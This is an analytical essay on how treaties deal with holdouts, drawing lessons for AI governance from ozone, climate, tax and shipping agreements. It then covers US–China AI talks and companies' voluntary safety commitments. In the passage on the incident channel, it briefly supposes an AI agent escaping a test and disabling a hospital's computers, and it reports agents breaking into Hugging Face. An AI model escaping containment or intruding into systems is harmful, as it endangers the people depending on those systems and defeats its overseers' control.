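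Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members a year after the treaty took effect. They also agreed to stop exporting CFCs to non-members, and then to stop buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Non-members that could show they were obeying the treaty's limits were exempt from these bans. Taiwan could not join because most governments don't recognise it as a state, but it followed the rules anyway to protect its exports.

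The Montreal Protocol's ban on importing CFC products from non-members countered leakage, since a country outside the treaty could otherwise have made cheap refrigerators with CFCs and sold them to members. Each country that joined also shrank the market open to those still outside. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and electronics, joined in 1992. The ban did members little harm because their own manufacturers gained when foreign competitors lost access, so it was more credible than a threat to drop their own limits on CFCs.

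China and India were less exposed to a trade ban because they could make CFCs for their large domestic markets. They used little in 1986, but hundreds of millions of households there were likely to buy refrigerators, which could have cancelled much of the reduction in CFC use elsewhere. Both governments wanted money and technology before they would join. In London in June 1990, the members set up a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The US government had opposed a new fund until shortly before the meeting. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China did so in June 1991 and India in June 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

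The members also tightened the limits over time. The UN's *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* explains that one set of changes, agreed in Copenhagen in 1992, bound all members without a new ratification. Rich countries ended nearly all use of CFCs by 1996, far sooner than the 1987 text required.

### Was Montreal simply an easy case?

Perhaps the Montreal Protocol worked because substitutes were cheap and the United States, the most important country, wanted it. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the limits would cost the United States about $21 billion over the following decades. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion with the treaty and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. The United States therefore had reason to act whatever other countries did, as at least one member of Olson's "privileged group"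 does. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer of CFCs, began supporting international limits in 1986. It expected to sell the substitutes, and it preferred a treaty to American rules that didn't bind its foreign rivals.

This explains why rich countries acted, but not why China and India gave up a chemical that was cheap to make, or why there were cheap substitutes. DuPont had scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely, so the prospect of limits helped to create the substitutes that reduced the cost of complying with them.

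Barrett gives the trade ban much of the credit, but its contribution is harder to judge because members hardly ever had to use it. The evidence comes mainly from who joined and when, and the fund was attracting developing countries at the same time. Most plausibly, low costs got the treaty started, and the trade ban and the fund brought in the countries that could have undone it.

Members could also detect cheating without inspectors. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so monitoring stations anywhere can measure the world's emissions. After 2012, emissions of CFC-11 rose when they should have been falling. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions dropped again within about two years of the first public report.

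### How the Kyoto Protocol gave Russia a veto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for rich and formerly communist countries, but none for developing countries such as China and India. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries in this way. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol, partly because it did not limit emissions from China and India.

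The Kyoto Protocol could take effect once 55 states had ratified it, including enough of the countries with emissions limits to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1 per cent of those emissions, so the other countries could still reach the threshold without it. Australia, with 2.1 per cent, soon refused as well. Each refusal made ratification by the remaining large countries more important.

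| Countries that stay out | Share of 1990 emissions left | Can the protocol start? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States, Australia | 61.8% | Yes |
| United States, Australia, Canada | 58.5% | Yes |
| United States, Australia, Japan | 53.3% | No |
| United States, Australia, Russia | 44.4% | No |

Japan and Russia could now each block the protocol, and both used that power to bargain. At talks in Bonn and Marrakesh later in 2001, other governments let them count more of the carbon absorbed by their forests towards their targets. Russia's allowance for managed forests almost doubled. Japan ratified in 2002, but Russia waited until the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, almost four years after Bush's refusal.

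Russia gave up little in return. Its target was to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had already fallen about a third below that because the Soviet economy had collapsed. It could also sell its unused allowance to other countries. The 55 per cent rule had given Russia a veto based on emissions from factories that had mostly closed, while China's fast-growing emissions did not count towards the threshold.

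Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. Its emissions were far above its target, and its environment minister argued that an agreement that did not cover the United States and China could not work. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained members but refused new targets for 2013 to 2020. The targets for that period covered only about 15 per cent of the world's emissions, and the amendment containing them took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the targets expired.

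All the countries that kept their first Kyoto targets met them, some by buying credits from others. The Soviet collapse and the 2008 financial crisis had made this much easier. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus another 30 per cent in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by refusing a target for that period. Kyoto also had no trade ban to discourage countries from staying out.

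### What Paris asks of its members

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept a similar entry rule, requiring 55 states with 55 per cent of global emissions to join, but let each country set its own target. It took effect in less than a year. The United States has since left twice, first from November 2020 to February 2021 and again in January 2026. No other country left during the first absence, and none had left by the time the second began.

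That is better than Kyoto's record, but the members of the Paris Agreement risk little by staying. They must submit a climate target every five years, pursue policies aimed at meeting it, and report their emissions and progress. The agreement sets no minimum for how ambitious a target must be and doesn't require members to achieve it. The committee that oversees compliance isn't allowed to punish members. Only about a dozen of the 195 members submitted new targets by the February 2025 deadline, and the rest suffered no penalty. A government that wants to burn more coal can therefore do so as a member and avoid the diplomatic trouble of leaving.

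The Paris Agreement may still have some influence, because reporting makes it easier for voters and investors to criticise a government. A country that has left can also rejoin, as the United States did in 2021. But the members have struggled to agree on anything more demanding. Their annual conference ended in failure on 22 November 2026 after a dispute about fossil fuels, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet* (2026).

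### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the American economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to make staying out of a climate agreement expensive. A club of countries would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from all other countries. The tariff would apply to all goods, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. This would make it simple to run, and exporters could not avoid it by sending the club only their cleanest goods.

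Suppose that a country sells the club $400 billion of goods a year and that adopting the carbon price would cost it $10 billion a year. If its exporters bear half of the tariff, the country stays out when the tariff is 3 per cent, which costs them $6 billion, and joins when it is 6 per cent, which costs them $12 billion. But if the club bought only $100 billion of its goods, the country would stay out even at 10 per cent, because the tariff would cost its exporters only $5 billion.

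Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 world regions, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. Without a tariff, no club survived at any of these prices, a more pessimistic result than that of Barrett's coalition model. Clubs with higher carbon prices needed higher tariffs on non-members. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 or 3 per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $50, it took around 5 per cent to sustain a large club. At $100, many regions stayed out even when the tariff was 10 per cent.

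The tariffs work in the model partly because the threat is credible. Members benefit from imposing them, since they collect the revenue and buy some imports more cheaply. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs, and a large outsider probably would. A uniform tariff would also break existing World Trade Organization rules, as Nordhaus acknowledged. Poor countries would have to pay for carbon cuts or lose sales, although they had done least to cause the problem. A club of a few small economies would have little trade to withhold, so it needs large members from the start.

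The European Union's carbon border charge, which began to apply in full in January 2026, is the closest existing measure to Nordhaus's tariff. It is much narrower because it covers only the carbon emitted in making a few products, such as steel, cement and fertiliser. It protects European producers from competitors that pay no carbon price, but puts little pressure on a country that mainly sells other products to Europe.

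### The global minimum tax after the American refusal

The global minimum tax is meant to stop large companies from moving their profits to countries with very low taxes. Governments negotiated it through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and set the minimum at 15 per cent. Its designers expected some countries to refuse, so they let other countries collect the tax that those countries did not.

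A group that earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent owes about another $10 million to reach the 15 per cent minimum. As GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) explains, the low-tax country may collect this top-up itself. If it does not, the parent company's country may do so, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can divide the top-up between them. A government that stays out therefore loses revenue without saving its companies any tax, which gives it a reason to join without persuasion or tariffs.

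The global minimum tax worked well as long as the countries that refused it were small. The United States helped design the rules in 2020 and 2021, but in January 2025 the Trump administration called them discriminatory, according to Accounting Times (2026). Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax on companies and investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. In June 2025 the other members of the G7, a group of large rich economies, agreed to exempt American corporate groups from part of the rules, and the US Treasury asked Congress to drop the retaliatory tax.

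On 5 January 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the OECD-led talks agreed to this exemption. It frees groups with American parents from top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits the group earns outside their borders. The official reason, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. However, the minimum tax applies to each country separately, while the United States lets a company average its foreign taxes across countries, so high taxes in one can make up for low taxes in another.

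American groups must still pay the top-up that a low-tax country charges on profits earned there, according to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* (2026). In the example, the group owes the $10 million if the country with the 5 per cent rate has adopted such a tax. If that country hasn't, a German group must pay the top-up elsewhere, but an American group doesn't have to. In return for the exemption, the other governments got a renewed commitment that each country has the first claim to tax low-taxed profits earned on its territory, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* (2026).

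The European Commission welcomed the January deal as stabilising the system. RegFollower (2026) reports that critics think it exempts powerful companies and gives up billions in revenue. The deal may also cause leakage. The tax lawyers Armitage and Perez (2026) say in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026* that it allows and perhaps encourages companies to locate in the United States.

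By August 2026 more than 60 countries had implemented the minimum tax, according to GGI. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026) reports that in September the participating countries published a procedure for reviewing one another's laws. So the agreement survived, but with weaker rules for companies from the most powerful country that refused it. Such an exemption is tolerable for a tax, because every other group that pays still adds revenue. It would be much less useful in an agreement where one exempt company could cause all the harm by itself.

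### How the United States delayed the shipping framework

Governments also tried to put a price on ships' emissions. In April 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency with 176 member states, approved the Net-Zero Framework. It would limit the greenhouse gases from each unit of fuel energy and charge ships that exceed the limits. The money would reward cleaner ships and help poorer countries. The rules would apply to large ocean-going ships, which produce over 85 per cent of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

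The IMO has long considered shipping tonnage as well as the number of states. A 1978 agreement on pollution needed 15 states with half the world's merchant tonnage before it took effect. Later changes need no such show of support, and parties that don't object are treated as consenting. Under the typical wording in IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* (2025), a change adopted by the committee takes effect unless one-third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object by a certain date. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40 per cent of the world's tonnage, so they have great influence under this rule. The United States registers only about 1 per cent.

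The United States used its markets and ports as leverage against the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework, which would put a global carbon price on shipping. In April 2025, 63 states voted for the framework and 16 oil producers voted against it, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* (2025). Before the adoption meeting in October, the United States threatened tariffs and port charges, and on the eve of the vote President Trump denounced the plan as a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping". Members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some countries that had supported the framework in April voted for the delay. Kuehne+Nagel's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* (2025) lists China among those voting for delay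 and Greece and Cyprus among the 21 that abstained.

This was the reverse of Nordhaus's club, because the country that refused threatened a trade penalty against those that wanted to join. It did so before they had an agreement they could use to respond. Each of these countries would have faced the penalty immediately, while the climate benefit was distant and shared with everyone.

American threats may have decided the October vote, but they don't explain all of the opposition. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026) gives October 2026 prices of $22.78 per gigajoule for conventional fuel and $48.47 for sustainable methanol. Low-carbon fuels made up less than 1 per cent of what ships used. Oil producers had their own reasons to object, and some countries with large shipping industries disliked the payments. When the committee met again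 in April 2026, 59 countries backed the framework as the basis for further work, but 51 still wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* (2026). Five countries had returned to supporting it, and ten that had abstained now supported it.

The United States asked the IMO in March 2026 to stop considering the framework. Talks in September and November produced no agreed text. The committee met again from 30 November, but used the day reserved for a vote on adoption to continue negotiating.

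It then approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline reopens the emission targets and might let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a fund. Some companies might profit from missing the targets, since they could earn a return on these investments. The rules could now start in 2029 at the earliest, and the next talks are in April 2027. The original framework formally remains available, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, thinks governments are increasingly unlikely to adopt it unchanged.

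Countries that want limits can act without those that refuse. The European Union has charged ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports since 2024, and a ship unloading in Rotterdam cannot avoid the charge by flying another flag. Schuler reports that shipping companies have repeatedly warned against a spread of regional rules, and 107 shipping organisations called for a workable global framework before the December meeting. Regional rules may therefore make a global agreement more attractive to the industry, although they have not yet persuaded the American government to support one.

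### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

A cheap substitute satisfied CFC users because they did not care which chemical cooled their food. Similarly, some AI customers, such as hospitals that use AI to read scans, may be satisfied with specialised models that no proposed training limit would affect. But a weaker model would not satisfy a government that wants the most capable AI in order to stay ahead of a rival. For such a government, the closest thing to a substitute would be a way to make very capable models safe without slowing them down much.

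The history of the Montreal Protocol gives some reason to hope that a credible limit on AI would speed up the search for a safe alternative, because companies would gain more from finding one. But DuPont already knew roughly which kinds of chemicals might replace CFCs, and nobody knows whether AI safety research is as close to success.

Payments may also be less effective at persuading holdouts to join an AI agreement than they were for ozone. The Montreal Protocol's fund paid poor countries the known, modest cost of changing their factories. The likely AI holdouts are rich, and a company that expects to dominate a huge industry would want compensation for the gains it thinks it would give up, which would be far more than the cost of new equipment.

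Members of an AI agreement can't measure AI activity as completely as they can measure CFCs. They can count chips and inspect data centres if a government lets them in, but no monitoring station can detect a secret training run the way stations in South Korea and Japan detected CFC-11 emissions. A fixed limit on chips would also restrain capability less as algorithms improve.

This also affects the rules for when a treaty takes effect. Suppose one state has 70 per cent of the world's AI chips, a second has 15 per cent, and all the others together have 15 per cent. If states with two-thirds of the chips must join, the treaty can start without the second state but not without the first. Any threshold above 85 per cent gives both a veto, so negotiators would be choosing who gets a veto when they chose the number. They would also have to choose a date for the count. Kyoto's 1990 figures gave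 Russia bargaining power long after its emissions had fallen, and an AI treaty's figures could be out of date within a year or two because companies are building data centres so quickly.

Trade is the condition that comes closest to holding, at least against China. The United States and its allies control much of the equipment for making advanced chips, and China wants more of those chips than it can make or buy. But the United States already restricts these sales, so it has less left to threaten. Members could offer to relax the restrictions if China accepted limits on training. The Montreal Protocol gave Taiwan a similar reason to comply by allowing trade with any outsider that followed its rules. China would have no such reason if it expected the restrictions to continue whatever it did.

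If the United States is the holdout, the other countries are in a much weaker position. They buy American chips and AI services and sell goods to American customers, so a trade dispute would hurt them quickly. In the tax case they accepted an exemption, and in the shipping case a majority voted for delay. They might resist American pressure longer over AI, because neither of those disputes involved a danger that governments thought could kill their citizens within a few years. But they would also be asking the United States to give up much more than a tax advantage.

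## What has happened when governments declined AI agreements?

The tax and shipping rules would have cost American companies money, which helps explain why the US government fought them. The AI agreements governments have made so far are much less demanding. None limits how capable a model may become or how much computation a company may use to train it. Leading states have still declined several of them, and each time the other governments went ahead.

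| Agreement | Supporters | United States | China | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Military AI blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Mostly European states | Signed | No | Signed |
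| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 governments and organisations | No | Yes | No |
| Military AI declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 states | No | No | Yes |
| UN scientific panel, vote of February 2026 | 117 states | Against | For | For |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | About 90 governments and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, warned that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Natorski points out that it balanced this warning with praise for AI's enormous opportunities. He finds the same balance in texts from the UN, the OECD and the military AI summits, which also tend to treat the spread of AI as inevitable. A government can endorse such a text and still build AI as fast as possible.

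China attended the next summit, in Seoul, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which proposed working out when a model's risks become severe. The United States, Britain and eight other members then set up a network of national AI safety institutes without China.

### The Paris statement of February 2025

The Paris summit produced a non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It called for AI to be open, transparent, safe and trustworthy, and warned against letting a few companies dominate the market. France, China, India, Germany and Japan were among its supporters, but the United States and Britain declined to sign.

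The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement for different reasons. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

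No supporter is known to have withdrawn because of the two refusals. The statement hadn't required governments to give anything up, so they had nothing to gain by withdrawing. India hosted the next summit a year later.

### A convention that can start without any AI power

The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding treaty in the table. It requires its parties to make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven countries from outside the Council, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate it, but China did not.

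The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. Iceland, Norway, San Marino and any two other signatories would be enough, so no leading AI state can block it by declining to ratify, as nine states have done with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Even so, none of the signatories had ratified the convention a year after it opened for signature.

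The negotiators had also weakened the text to keep the United States involved. The convention applies fully to public authorities, but each party can decide how to deal with the risks from private companies, and no party has to apply it to national security. The Biden administration signed it the day it opened for signature, in September 2024. President Trump took office four months later, and the United States has not ratified the convention, but the concessions remain in the text.

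### Military AI and the summit in A Coruña

States have found it harder to agree about weapons. Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 under a UN convention that works by consensus, so any one government could block a result. After ten years, the talks had produced no treaty.

A separate series of summits on military AI avoids this problem by letting each state decide whether to endorse the final document. About 60 did so in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. At the next summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Its 20 principles affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and called for clear chains of command, thorough testing and some sharing of information about national oversight.

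The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, with governments afraid to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. That may explain the fall in support, since the 2026 principles were more concrete than those of 2024. But delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some governments reluctant to sign anything jointly. The American refusal may also have discouraged others. With several possible causes, one summit is not enough to show that one government's refusal leads others to refuse.

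### How New Delhi brought both powers back

Two weeks after A Coruña, the United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, as did Britain. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI and proposed voluntary ways to share AI's benefits, such as giving more countries access to computing power and tested tools. It emphasized economic growth more than the Bletchley Declaration had.

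The United States had not changed its position on international rules. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could accept the New Delhi text because it created no international authority and left each government free to act as it liked. Organisers can get every leading state to sign a text like this, but the signatures are little evidence of whether any of those states would accept a restriction.

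### The UN panel that the United States voted against

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. One is a panel of 40 scientists who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. The panel is not allowed to recommend specific policies or deal with military uses. The other is an annual dialogue among governments, whose first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

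The UN General Assembly appointed the scientists on its AI panel in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour, and the panel went ahead with American scientists among its members.

This refusal did little immediate damage, because scientists can review published research without a government's approval. It could matter more later, because American companies hold much of the evidence about the most capable models and the panel cannot order them to release it.

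The American position had also hardened since 2024. That year the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology, and each government supported the other's resolution.

### Washington and Beijing start to talk

The two governments have been more willing to deal with each other directly. They first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but did not meet again in that format before he left office. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a new dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

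The first session took place that September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Combining the subjects was convenient because the two men already met regularly, but it could make the AI talks vulnerable to the next tariff dispute.

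Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced commitments to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and does not mention an agreement on the term.

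Neither list of results defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

If an AI agent built by an American company escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A prompt American warning could prevent that, so both governments have reason to want a channel for such warnings. But Washington can only warn Beijing about accidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies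 report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought an obvious trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents using OpenAI's models had done something similar to Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models.

A government that reports an accident may also reveal what its models can do and how badly it supervises them. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

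On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, but he did not propose that either country slow down.

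### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding.

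Bessent's two phrases set different standards. A drone could never choose a target by itself if humans had to take part in every military decision, but it could do so in a small attack if they had to take part only in major actions. A written agreement would have had to specify which standard applied and what counts as a major action.

Official Chinese accounts of the meeting were less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Xinhua, said Xi wanted the two countries to guard against the dangers of AI and keep it under human control. That is consistent with Bessent's description, but the report mentioned no agreement about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone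 would monitor it.

Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer promise in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that commitment. In Shenzhen, the two countries and Russia issued a written declaration on nuclear risks but no text on military AI, so the leaders were not avoiding written commitments altogether.

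Compliance with even a carefully worded agreement would be hard to verify. A drone's software determines whether it needs a person's approval to attack, and that software could be changed after an inspection. A person can also approve a machine's choices without properly considering them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that commanders under pressure could rely on machine recommendations unless there were clear limits. He said the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. The United States is moving in the same direction. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

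The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the United States and China had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, though it is unclear whether the round took place as planned. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. A wider agreement is unlikely there because the United States is hosting the summit and has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

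### What the two governments want

American officials object to international control and fear coming second. Kratsios welcomed talks with China in September but said they must not drift towards global governance. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's argument that Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. If Bessent is right, a slowdown would leave Americans less safe unless China slowed down too and the United States could confirm it.

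This position allows some rules. Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he was open to reasonable ones as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

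Beijing does not want a slowdown either. In 2025 it set a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI devices and applications by 2027. It wants international rules to come mainly from the UN, and has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation based in Shanghai. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 mostly poorer countries, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese officials argue that every country should have a say in AI and a share of its benefits.

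Both positions suit the governments that hold them. The United States has the strongest companies, so it has the most to lose from rules written by countries without strong companies of their own. China can expect many developing countries to support it at the UN, where each has one vote. But China's preference for the UN has not led it to accept limits on its own forces, and it did not join the military declarations in Seoul and A Coruña.

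The United States and China also have reasons to distrust each other's proposals. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. China could see an American request for limits on training as another attempt to keep it behind, while the United States can see Chinese calls for equal access to AI as an attempt to get around the chip controls. Xi was asking for something the chip rules are meant to prevent when he told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's AI strengths rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*.

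### How much this says about a limit on training

A treaty that capped training would require its members to give up models they could otherwise build, while a holdout kept building them. None of the agreements in the table put its supporters in that position, so their survival can't show how long governments would stay in a treaty that did.

The refusals are a little more helpful for predicting how a government would respond to a treaty, especially when its reasons are known. A government that turns down a vague statement because it dislikes international rules may well turn down a limit enforced through inspections. However, the Paris statement offered the United States nothing in return, while a treaty on AI training would also limit China. Britain declined partly because the text was too weak on security, so it might prefer a stricter agreement.

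Acceptance can also be short-lived. The United States endorsed the Seoul documents and signed the Council of Europe's convention under one president, then declined the Paris and A Coruña texts under the next. The oldest agreement in the table is three years old, much younger than the Mine Ban Convention was when its first members left.

The incident channel may provide better evidence, because using it could require a government to accept a disadvantage for the sake of shared safety. Washington or Beijing would do this if it reported an embarrassing accident that the other had not noticed, whereas signing the declarations required no such sacrifice.

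## What if the refuser is a company?

The US and Chinese governments can each order companies in their territory to limit AI training, whether or not the companies agree, though nobody can order either government to do so. An agreement needs a company's consent only while it is voluntary for companies.

Courts can sometimes bind a company too. In November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The groups argue that the companies are endangering public health and breaking the state's unfair competition law. They may well lose, but if they won, the companies would have to obey the court's order.

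### Moving abroad, open models and politics

A company that disliked a limit might try to move abroad. It could move its headquarters easily, but it would also need data centres, thousands of advanced chips, engineers and customers, and governments can regulate all of these. The United States controls exports of advanced chips, so it could block shipments to the company's new location. To escape the limit, the company would need a country outside the agreement that had plenty of electricity and was willing to offend the members.

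Governments also try to keep control of companies that leave. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government opened a review of the sale anyway. A company's threat to leave works better against a smaller country acting alone. If only Britain limited training, Google DeepMind could train its models in California.

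Openly released models are harder to control. A law can stop a company from publishing a model's weights, but once they are public, anyone can copy them and no later law can recall the copies. One release can permanently defeat safeguards against misuse at that level of capability, because users can remove the safeguards from their copies. It does less damage to a limit on training. People can run and adapt the published model, but building a much stronger one still takes a large data centre, which inspectors can find.

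A company may also persuade its government not to use its authority. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety plans. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it, although he gave his own reasons. The next year investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

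Governments can overrule companies, but the most serious exception is when a company persuades its government to refuse a treaty. If lobbying keeps the United States out, nobody can compel it to join. The Chinese government is less exposed to such pressure. In 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares two days before trading was due to begin.

### What companies have signed

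Laws take time, so companies' voluntary promises matter in the meantime. Three sets of promises have covered most of the leading American companies.

| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | One chapter of three | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | No |
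| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | No |

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each policy was to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

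By March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had counted 12 companies with published policies. Z.ai was not among them. xAI had published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which the company denied.

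None of these companies was penalized. Most of those near the frontier did publish a document, which was the easier part of the promise. The harder part, holding back a dangerous model, depends on thresholds that each company chooses and can revise.

The European Union's code of practice explains how companies can meet the AI Act's legal requirements for general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said that other parts would harm innovation. No Chinese company was on the European Commission's list of signatories that August.

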